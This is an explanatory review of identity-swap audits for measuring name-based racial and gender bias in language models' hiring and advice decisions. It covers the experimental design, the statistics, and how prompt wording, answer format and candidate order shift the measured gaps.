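# How prompt wording, task design and realistic use change the results of identity-swap audits of language models

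## How an identity-swap audit works

An identity-swap audit tests a language model for bias. An auditor gives the model two inputs that differ only in a sign of someone's identity, most often a name, and compares the outputs. Researchers have used the method on hiring, lending, medical triage and salary advice.

Audit results often conflict, even for models with the same name. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored résumés and gave women higher scores than otherwise similar men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a model also called GPT-3.5 made yes-or-no decisions and advanced men more often than women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) cites two résumé studies of the same date-stamped version of ChatGPT, one of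 which reported extensive gender and racial bias while the other reported none.

### The field experiments behind the method

The design of identity-swap audits comes from labour economics. Economists could not use survey data to tell whether employers treat equally qualified Black and White applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record. Some researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors match in everything except race, and the actors knew the study's purpose. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used written applications instead of actors. Their experiment is the best-known example of a correspondence audit, in which researchers send real employers matched fictitious applications under different names and count the replies.

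Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose names using frequencies in Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They excluded Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black by frequency, because respondents did not reliably associate them with Black people.

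Résumés with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and résumés with Black names 6.45% of the time, a gap of 3.20 percentage points (pp). Eight extra years of experience would have raised the callback rate by about as much. Most employers (88%) treated the two groups alike, mainly because they called no one back. The gap came from the remaining advertisements, with White names doing better in 111 and Black names in 46.

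Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment at 108 large companies, with 83,643 online applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 pp. That is about two-thirds of the older gap in percentage points, but the relative gap was only 9%, compared with 50% in the older experiment, because these employers contacted many more applicants of both groups. Men and women heard back about equally often overall, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 pp across companies. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these biases roughly cancelled out in the average.

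### From employers to language models

People had already tried the same swap on simpler software. Geiger and colleagues recall that journalists and social media users tested matched sentences on Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is, and that early versions rated "I am a white man" far less toxic than "I am a black woman".

A language model can assess a whole application, which makes the full correspondence design possible. Veldanda et al. (2023), in *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt by asking models to match résumés to job categories and to summarise them. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, explains that models have an advantage over human recruiters as subjects because a model accessed through a programming interface can handle each request with no memory of the last. A recruiter who gets the same résumé under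 two names may well notice, so field researchers have to vary the documents, and Kline and colleagues also left a day or two between pairs. Lippens could send ChatGPT 18 applicants for each of 1,920 vacancies, with CVs identical apart from the name, and finish all 34,560 in about eight hours.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show why an identity swap is more informative than comparing real applicants. They first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district, much as New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only the top rating of 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, and even a clear difference might have reflected the applicants'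 qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race or gender while leaving the rest the same.

Gao and colleagues rebuilt the design of Kline and colleagues for fourteen models, with 24,024 matched pairs for each. An and colleagues instead drew work history, education and skills at random for about 361,000 résumés and relied on the large sample to even out quality between groups. Both methods make the groups comparable, but only matched pairs let an auditor identify a particular decision that changed with the name.

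Auditors of language models also have to make choices that field researchers never did. An employer already has a vacancy, a way of reading résumés and a way of replying, but an auditor testing a model has to supply all three.

### The parts of an audit

Take an invented case. An auditor sends a model this text:

> You are helping a furniture shop fill a customer service job. The job requires two years of work with customers and basic spreadsheet skills. Applicant: Emily Walsh. Experience: three years at a hotel front desk, one year in a call centre. Education: associate degree in business. Should the shop invite this applicant to a phone interview? Answer only "yes" or "no".

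In a separate request, the auditor sends this:

> You are helping a furniture shop fill a customer service job. The job requires two years of work with customers and basic spreadsheet skills. Applicant: Lakisha Washington. Experience: three years at a hotel front desk, one year in a call centre. Education: associate degree in business. Should the shop invite this applicant to a phone interview? Answer only "yes" or "no".

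The prompts in an identity-swap audit differ only in the name. The auditor chooses everything else, including what to measure and which model to test, neither of which appears in the prompts.

| Part | In the invented case | In published audits |
|---|---|---|
| Base material: the content that stays the same across identities | Two past jobs and a degree | Gaebler and colleagues used real résumés with interview transcripts; Lippens filled in a CV template |
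| Identity signal: whatever tells the model who the person is | A full name | Gaebler and colleagues changed names and pronouns; Geiger and colleagues changed pronouns only |
| Prompt template: the fixed text, with slots for names, résumés or questions | The sentences around the applicant's details | Gao and colleagues used one template throughout; Gaebler and colleagues also tried reworded ones |
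| Task and context | Screening for a phone interview at a shop | Veldanda et al. had models sort résumés into job categories; Geiger and colleagues asked for salary advice |
| Answer format | Yes or no | An and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100; Geiger and colleagues asked for a sum of money |
| Measure | Difference in the share of "yes" | Gaebler and colleagues compared mean ratings, in standard deviations |
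| Model and settings | Still to choose | Lippens used the GPT-3.5 version of 13 June 2023 and varied its temperature, the setting for how random the output is |

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute; it may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callback rates with the typical education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship. An identity signal may also fail to register at all. Gaebler and colleagues had the models report each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the reports matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, a gap of zero could mean either equal treatment or a signal too weak to have any effect.

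Even with a strong signal, the audit measures only that signal's effect. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screening system that deletes names and pronouns before the model rates anyone. It would pass a name-swap audit perfectly, although other details in the application could still reveal identity. This is a practical concern, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which demographic identity leaked from the prose of anonymised résumés in nine models.

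The model and date belong on the list because providers keep changing the models they serve. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) is a thirteen-month audit of how models judge venture pitches. During the audit, providers retired two of the tested models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is the difference in outcome between two identity groups on otherwise identical inputs. For yes-or-no answers, it is the share of "yes" answers for one group minus the share for the other, in percentage points. Researchers subtract in different orders, so the meaning of a plus or minus sign depends on the study. A positive number means that White or male names did better in Gao and colleagues' results, but that women or minority applicants did better in Gaebler and colleagues' results.

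Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 pairs like the one above, with various jobs and work histories in the slots. In 960 pairs the model gives both versions the same answer. In 28 pairs only the White name gets a "yes", and in 12 pairs only the Black name does. The 960 matching pairs add equally to both groups' totals, so the gap in "yes" rates is (28 − 12) / 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

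Could a split of 28 to 12 be luck? McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the pairs with different answers. If the names made no systematic difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 40 of them would split somewhere near 20 to 20. With *b* for one count and *c* for the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

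where the subtracted 1 is a small correction for working with whole counts. Here it comes to (|28 − 12| − 1)² / 40 = 225 / 40, or about 5.6. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value this large about 2% of the time. The auditor has fair evidence of a gap, though not overwhelming evidence.

The pairs with matching answers affect the size of the gap but not the test statistic. If the same 28 and 12 pairs had come from a total of 10,000, the statistic would still be 5.6, but the gap would be a tenth as large, at 0.16 pp. A reader therefore needs both numbers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs in which only the White name got a "yes" and 443 in which only the Black name did. Over 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 pp favouring White names, with a statistic of about 186. Chance can't plausibly explain a statistic that large, but the name made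 no difference to the decision in 94% of pairs.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they often are not. Gao and colleagues built four pairs from each job posting, so they also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, and their main conclusions did not change. When an auditor runs many tests, some will look significant by chance. For an audit of fourteen models, the strictest common correction requires a p-value below 0.36% for each model, so the result in the invented example, at about 2%, would not count as significant.

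A small gap in scores is easier to interpret when it is converted into a difference in hiring rates. An and colleagues found that women scored about 0.45 points higher than men on a scale of 0 to 100. They then assumed that an employer hires everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of applicants. Under that rule, Black women were 1.7 percentage points and White women 1.4 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar White men, while Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely. A different cutoff would give different figures.

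### What a gap can establish

A large test statistic shows that the same template, model and settings would produce the gap again on new résumés of the same kind. It does not show whether the gap would appear with other prompts or in real use. Collecting more pairs with the same template does not help with either question, because it only measures that template's gap more precisely.

An auditor has to vary the prompt to learn whether a result holds for other prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rate the same applicant profiles, make yes-or-no decisions about them and rank them. They concluded that an audit certifies only "the interface and wording it tests". Gaebler and colleagues tested a narrower set of changes with GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions, left out a step in which the model first summarised the candidate, supplied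 the résumé without the interview, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Women and minority applicants kept their moderate advantage each time. These results are decent evidence about how GPT-3.5 rates would-be teachers, but they don't cover yes-or-no decisions or rankings, because every variant asked for a rating.

Ecological validity is the extent to which a test result, such as a gap found in an audit, holds in real use. The field experiments had much of it because real employers were filling real vacancies in their usual way. Even so, Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they measured callbacks rather than job offers, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. Audits of models are further from real use. An and colleagues note that their own study covered only entry-level jobs at a single moment in time, and used very brief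 job descriptions and résumés in a standard format that were probably simpler than real ones.

Using real texts brings an audit somewhat closer to actual use but gives the auditor less control. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in real texts the topic, syntax and story vary along with the identity, which makes bias hard to separate from everything else. It also found a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic and on real data, which is encouraging, although the measurements could still differ in size. Doubt about synthetic tests is greatest for what Kristian Lum and colleagues call trick tests, which are short, contrived bias tests removed from any real use.

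## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

In the furniture shop example, the auditor asked, "Should the shop invite this applicant to a phone interview?" The auditor could instead have asked, "Is this applicant worth a phone interview?" A human manager would probably treat these as the same question, but a language model may not. If the gap between Emily and Lakisha changes with the wording, the auditor has to work out why.

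### Why a rewording can move the gap

The new wording may shrink the gap between groups only because it raises the rate of "yes" answers for everyone. Suppose the model answers "yes" for 50% of applicants with White names, and a Black name always cuts the odds of a "yes" (the number of "yes" answers for every "no") by a fifth. The odds are then 1 for White names and 0.8 for Black names, so the "yes" rate for Black names is 44.4% and the gap is 5.6 percentage points. If a friendlier wording raises the rate for White names to 95%, the odds become 19 for White names and 15.2 for Black names, and the rate for Black names rises to 93.8%. The gap is now 1.2 percentage points, although a Black name still cuts the odds by a fifth.

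A rewording can also change how the model responds to identity, and only this kind of change is a change in bias. For example, if a Black name halved the odds under the new question, the model would have become more biased. Applicants experience the percentage-point gap whatever its cause, so an employer should care about it. But an auditor who wants to know whether the wording made the model more biased should also look at the odds.

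A change in the answers after rewording may also be noise, because models often answer differently when they receive exactly the same prompt again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites measurements on six models acting as clinical agents, which changed their action in between 2.5% and 23.7% of exact repeats. An auditor who rewords a prompt and sees 10% of answers change can therefore tell little about the effect of the wording without also rerunning the original prompt.

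### Early evidence from short templates

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers had already found that bias tests were sensitive to wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote templates from four established tests by hand. They changed the tense, swapped active for passive voice, replaced words with synonyms or added harmless phrases. They tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

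One test measured whether the model rated sentences such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" as more positive when the person was male or female. Rewording the template changed the result in 13 of 40 cases. Nine rewordings turned a significant advantage for male versions into no significant difference, three did the opposite, and one switched the advantage from male to female. A small change in the measured difference can move a result across the significance threshold, so the count of 13 probably overstates how much the bias changed.

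The other tests produced larger swings. In one, the model was given a sentence like "An accountant bought a car" and asked whether "A woman bought a car" followed from it. The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell. Putting both sentences into the passive voice reversed the difference between female and male versions, from −0.114 to +0.175. In a fill-in-the-blank test with the template "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the figure to 67%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Changing the tense alters the meaning slightly, but hardly enough to justify tripling the figure.

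In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied formatting, which carries even less meaning than a choice of synonym. They cite a report by Armen Aghajanyan that an internal model's accuracy on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, rose by 6 to 10 points when the answer options read "(A)" instead of "A". Many bias scores also come from multiple-choice answers, so they could change for the same reason.

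### Bias scores under varied prompts

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested whether prompt wording changes measured bias. They used 2,016 gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice bias benchmark. In a typical question, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model has to choose who the secretary was. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is "not enough information", while the clear version adds a sentence that gives the answer. The bias score runs from −100 to 100, and a positive score means the model leans towards stereotypes.

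Hida and colleagues gave these questions to 12 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, in nine formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the options were labelled with capital or lowercase letters. Each model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by 5 to 12 points on ambiguous questions and by 13 to 34 points on clear ones. The format also affected which models looked most biased. On ambiguous questions, the correlation between the models' scores under two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77, depending on the pair. Adding four worked examples to the prompt often narrowed these differences but did not remove them.

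Some of this is probably noise. Even with worked examples, the OPT and Falcon models got only about a third of the clear questions right, no better than guessing among three options, and guesses are unlikely to be consistent. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Hida and colleagues took the most probable option letter as the model's answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring methods, including ones based on probabilities. It found much less variation across twelve templates when a language model judged the answers, though it measured performance and not bias. Guessing can't explain everything. Llama 2 13B got 53% of the clear questions right with worked examples, one of the better results, yet without them its bias score moved by 34 points, the most of any model.

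*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and separately measured the noise from rewording the question. Eight models were asked five versions of the same yes-or-no question about each of 200 stereotyped statements. Two of the versions were "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

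To measure how much of the instability came from the wording, Gan and colleagues tested 320 of the pairings with three different wordings and with the same request repeated three times. The answer changed in 10.5% of pairings when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it did not, so more than half of the instability would have appeared without any rewording. The difference of about 4 percentage points had a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.5 points, but the interval included zero once the analysis allowed for there being only eight models.

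Although individual answers changed only slightly, each model's rate of agreement with stereotypes varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models was mostly stable, but the "as written" version ordered 14% of model pairs differently from the overall ranking.

Neither of these studies swapped identities, so their results apply only partly to identity-swap audits. If a new wording makes a model more agreeable in general, the model will agree with more stereotypes and its bias score will rise. In an identity-swap audit, both versions of the prompt use the same wording, so a general increase in agreeableness mostly cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Gaps from identity swaps should therefore change less with wording than stereotype scores do, except where acceptance rates are close to 0% or 100%.

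### Identity-swap audits with many prompts

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested how prompt style changes the results of an identity-swap audit of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to write yes-or-no questions about people, and kept 70 scenarios ranging from small business loans to organ transplants. They filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. They recorded the probability of a "yes" and compared its log odds, partly because differences in probability can only be small when nearly everyone gets a "yes". A score of zero means the same treatment as a 60-year-old White man, and a score of +1.0 means that a 50% chance of a "yes" would rise to 73%.

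Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and people of other races over White people. It disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the scenarios in six ways:

- in the first person
- as a formal bulleted list
- as a list of pros and cons
- with emotional phrases such as "This choice is incredibly important"
- with typing errors and missing words
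- with coded hints of prejudice, such as a wish for a "clean-cut all-American type"

Claude 2.0 favoured broadly the same groups in every style, but the size of the advantage varied. Emotional phrasing made it larger and the formal list made it smaller. Because the scores use log odds, a general change in how favourable the answers were is unlikely to explain this. The style seems to have changed how strongly identity affected the answers. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (2025) also found that style matters. Informal wording lowered bias scores in Llama 2 13B by up to 8.33%.

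Tamkin and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. One of their most successful additions to the prompt told the model that discrimination was illegal, and another asked it to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected characteristics. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, and the decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals. The scores varied about as much between ordinary styles as between the various instructions against bias, so an auditor's incidental choice of style could matter as much as a deliberate attempt to make the model fairer. The instructions may also be unreliable, since in the smaller models that Hida and colleagues tested, the same sentence against stereotypes could help under one format and do harm under another.

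Careless wording can also change what an answer means. The method of Tamkin and colleagues requires "yes" to be good for the person described. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two scenarios that break this rule, one about blocking a caller and one about permanently suspending an account. A model that favoured Black people would say "yes" less often to suspending them, and the audit would count this as bias against them. Only two of the 70 scenarios have this problem, so they would shrink the average score by only about 6% if the model's preference were equally strong in every scenario.

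Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found that the direction of bias was largely stable across 42 prompt templates. They asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle, what salary to propose or how likely the person was to win an election. They used 40 names and repeated each prompt 100 times, for 168,000 responses. White and male names did better in most cases, and the results were similar for five other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The one consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favoured Black athletes. The results also changed for advice on buying a house, where including a description of the house introduced a racial gap and reversed the gender gap.

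The 42 templates cover 14 tasks, each presented with no extra detail, with a description, and with a description plus a relevant number, such as a car's market value. The number removed most of the gaps. The results are good evidence that GPT-4's preference for White and male names extended across many tasks, but they don't show how rephrasing the question about the bicycle would change the result. The wording hardly varied, since the prompts typically included instructions to reply only with a number and give a best guess. The chess and election prompts also did not allow an answer of exactly 50%, which ruled out the most natural way of expressing no preference and may have created gaps that a freer question would not have.

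An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) tested five phrasings of the same request in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. (They are a different team from the An and colleagues who had GPT-3.5 score résumés.) They asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the result of a job application. The prompt did not give the result, so the model had to choose it. They combined the five phrasings with 41 job settings and four levels of qualification to make 820 templates, and used 300 first names. The models wrote more than two million emails, which a simple classifier sorted into acceptances and rejections.

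The acceptance rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in many settings, but the most favoured group varied. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, women generally did better than men. When it called the applicant "somewhat qualified", White men did especially well. An, Acquaye and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as prompt-sensitive, but this evidence comes from changing the job and the qualifications. They averaged the results over the five phrasings, which makes the averages less dependent on any single phrasing but does not show whether the phrasing made a difference.

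Their figures for Mistral 7B do show how the overall acceptance rate can distort a comparison between prompts:

| Description of the applicant | Black women accepted | Hispanic men accepted | Gap favouring Black women | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly qualified" | 99.00% | 98.22% | 0.8 pp | 1.8 |
| "Somewhat qualified" | 51.24% | 45.11% | 6.1 pp | 1.3 |

The weaker description made the gap almost eight times as large in percentage points, but the advantage of Black women became smaller when measured in odds. For White women and White men, however, the response to identity did change. Their acceptance rates were almost identical when they were described as "highly qualified", but when they were described as "somewhat qualified", White men led by 9.9 percentage points and had about 1.5 times the odds of acceptance.

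### A wording effect that came from sampling

In their 2026 hiring audit, Vohra and Ravikiran tested plain paraphrases of the prompt on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The original prompt asked the model to "rate" an application's priority from 1 to 5. One paraphrase asked it to "score" the priority, and another asked it to "assign" a priority level. Black names had a very slight advantage under the original wording. Under one of the paraphrases, they appeared to fall 0.32 standard deviations behind White names, which would have been a large reversal.

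The gap between Black and White names came from a flaw in how the test assigned names to applications, not from the paraphrase. The main audit paired every application with every name, but the paraphrase test used only some of these pairs to save requests. The cycle of names lined up with the cycle of applications, so each application kept receiving names from the same part of the list, and Black names appeared more often on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications given Black names in this test had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those given White names.

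An invented example shows how this error works. A model rates one strong application 4 and one weak application 2, whatever the name and whatever the wording. The auditor sends eight copies under each wording:

| Wording | Black names: strong / weak copies | White names: strong / weak copies | Average for Black names | Average for White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
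| Reworded | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

After the rewording, White names score one point higher on average only because the mix of applications has changed. The strong application always gets a 4 and the weak one always gets a 2. Sending more copies in the same proportions would make the false gap look more certain without shrinking it.

Vohra and Ravikiran corrected the error by comparing the two groups on the same applications, and the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They also reran the test with equal numbers of each group on every application. The effects of the two paraphrases were then +0.01 and −0.01, with 95% intervals within ±0.07. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect, at least for these two paraphrases and this task.

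The error is easy to make because an auditor who adds wordings often cuts costs by sending fewer applications under each. A simple check is to take the applications assigned to each group under the new wording and compare their ratings under the old one. If those ratings already differ between the groups, the wording may not have caused the new gap.

### When the wording matters

Vohra and Ravikiran changed a few words in a short instruction and kept the application the same. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios, and some of their versions hinted at what the person asking wanted to hear. This difference may explain why only Tamkin and colleagues found that the size of the identity-swap gap changed, although they also used an older model and a different range of tasks. For recent models, replacing one neutral instruction with another probably has little effect on the gap. A rewording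 is more likely to affect the gap if it changes the tone of the request, how strong the applicant is said to be, or what a "yes" means.

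## How the form of the answer changes the result

In the furniture shop example, the auditor asked for a yes or no. The auditor could also have asked for a score from 1 to 5, a ranking of Emily and Lakisha, or a split of a $1,000 training budget between them. A slight bias towards one name could produce a wide gap in one format and none in another.

### What each format can register

Suppose the model's assessment of an applicant is a hidden number, and a White name raises it slightly. The auditor sees only the model's answer.

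Rounding scores to whole points can hide or exaggerate a small difference between names. An applicant who would score 3.9 under one name and 4.0 under the other gets a 4 both times, while one who would score 3.45 and 3.55 gets a 3 and a 4. Averaging over many varied applicants still reveals the difference, unless nearly all of them would score close to 4 before rounding.

A yes-or-no answer has a single cutoff, so the name matters only for applicants near it. In a ranking, any preference for one name is enough to put one of two identical résumés first, but a slight preference won't lift a weak applicant above a strong one. A dollar amount can vary in small steps, so a slight preference could appear as a difference of a few dollars, unless the model gives everyone the same amount.

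| Answer format | How a small lean appears | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Score | One group's average is slightly higher | Almost everyone gets the same round number |
| Yes or no | Applicants near the cut-off change sides | The model accepts or rejects almost everyone |
| Choice or ranking | Closely matched applicants swap places | Applicants differ widely in quality, or the model declares a tie |
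| Divided sum | One group gets slightly more | The model splits the money equally |

### Cut-offs and ceilings

Suppose the hidden numbers follow a bell curve and a White name raises them by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. The shop accepts everyone above a cut-off. The name changes the outcome only for applicants whom the shift carries across the cut-off, and their share is roughly

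gap ≈ 0.05 × height of the bell curve at the cut-off

The curve is tallest in the middle, so a cut-off there affects the most people.

| Share accepted | Height of the curve | Gap favouring White names | Gap as a share of the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 2.0 pp | 4% |
| 10% | 0.175 | 0.9 pp | 9% |
| 95% | 0.103 | 0.5 pp | 0.5% |

The model treats the names the same way in all three rows. But if the shop accepts a tenth of applicants instead of half, the gap halves in percentage points and doubles in relative terms. Yes-or-no audits are therefore hard to compare without their acceptance rates.

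When a model accepts every candidate, a gap of zero in acceptance rates is not evidence of equal treatment. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a closing section on community work and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic backgrounds. Every résumé met all the mandatory requirements, and most of the models shortlisted every candidate. The scores were more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, any difference between minority and Anglo candidates that the models had in common was less than 0.13 points.

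A cut-off can also turn trivial differences in scores into different outcomes. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote a résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 variations of each by adding languages, hobbies and activities that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. Eighteen models scored every version from 1 to 100, and only versions with the top score for a job made the shortlist. If the additions had made no difference, all 41 versions would have tied for the top score. On average, a group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs. The best and worst groups were about 6 percentage points apart, so most of the shortfall was common to all groups.

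Tan and colleagues also had the models compare each version directly with the one without additions. The ethnic ordering was similar in both formats, with Chinese and Caucasian candidates ahead of Malay and Indian ones, but the gender result changed. When the models gave scores, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, men still ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women ranked higher among Malay and Indian candidates.

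### Forced choices and ties

A model asked to choose between two applicants must name one even if it has no preference. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked them to pick the more suitable candidate. Each pair was used twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender had the better CVs. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

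Rozado then asked the models to score each CV by itself, from 1 to 10. Women again did better, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

*BayesJudge* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such judgements, shows why a forced choice is hard to interpret. Call the share of cases with a real preference for candidate A π_A, the share of real ties π_T, and the share of those ties that the model breaks in favour of A *a*. The auditor observes only how often the model chooses A:

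q = π_A + aπ_T

Many combinations of preferences and ties give the same *q*. Rozado's 56.9% would fit models that preferred the woman's application in 57% of cases and the man's in 43%. It would also fit models that had no preference in 86% of cases, split those choices evenly, and preferred the woman's application in the other 14%. Every case could even have been a tie in which the models chose the woman slightly more often than the man. All of these are unequal treatment, but in the last case the gap would disappear if the models could declare a tie.

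Chen and Xiao tested the effect of allowing ties by pairing each résumé that had ethnic hints with the same résumé minus the closing section, in both orders. When the prompt allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs. When it forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

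Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because it disappeared once the models could declare a tie. They attribute it to list position and a preference for résumés with fuller content. That explains much of it, but a tie option can also hide a real preference that is too slight to show when the model doesn't have to choose. Which format matters more depends on how the model is used. If an employer's software makes the model pick one person, the forced-choice gap will affect applicants, whatever its cause.

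Other research suggests that comparison itself magnifies small preferences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that models grading text favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers than when they graded each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that models avoided ties when comparing two equally good answers, but often gave both the same score when grading them separately. Neither study was an identity-swap audit, but *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for social bias, with GPT-4 less likely to make biased decisions when it did not have to compare people.

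### The order of the candidates

Models often favour a candidate for being in a particular place in the list. Rozado's models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for first place. This was a bigger effect than gender. Each gender came first in half of the presentations, so the two averages together imply the following rates:

| Order of the CVs | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
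|---|---|---|
| Woman first | about 70% | about 30% |
| Man first | about 43% | about 57% |

An auditor who always listed women first would have found a strong preference for women, while always listing men first would have shown a preference for men. *BayesJudge* points out that an audit using only one order can't separate a preference for a candidate from a preference for a position. With both orders, the auditor can average the log odds of choosing the woman to find the preference for women, and take half the difference to find the effect of position. For Rozado's figures, the odds are about 1.35 to 1 in favour of women and about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the candidate listed first.

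The position a model favours can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of résumés and pairs of paint colours. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With three lower-quality options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku tended to pick the middle one. An auditor who measures the position effect on strong résumés therefore can't use that measurement to correct results for weak ones.

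Position also affected the choice much more than gender did in these tests. GPT-4o-mini chose the person in the favoured position 93.6% of the time when comparing two people of the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when comparing a man and a woman. When it departed from that position in the mixed pairs, it nearly always chose the woman. Yin and colleagues deliberately used options of similar quality, so position would probably matter less in an ordinary pool of applicants.

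Showing both orders removes the position effect from the average, but it can leave a real preference hidden. Yin and colleagues give an example in which option A is worth 5.0 to the model, option B is worth 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. At temperature 0, where the model's answers hardly vary, the first option always wins because the 0.2 is more than the difference between A and B. Each option therefore wins half the time over the two orders, and the auditor sees no preference. If a higher temperature adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. That is 62.5% overall, so the auditor can now see the preference for B.

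### Choosing a candidate and setting a salary

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of one model giving opposite results. It tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on two tasks with the same 320 first names. In the first task, the models saw eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and picked one person for a job. The prompt described the candidates only as having similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose white women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

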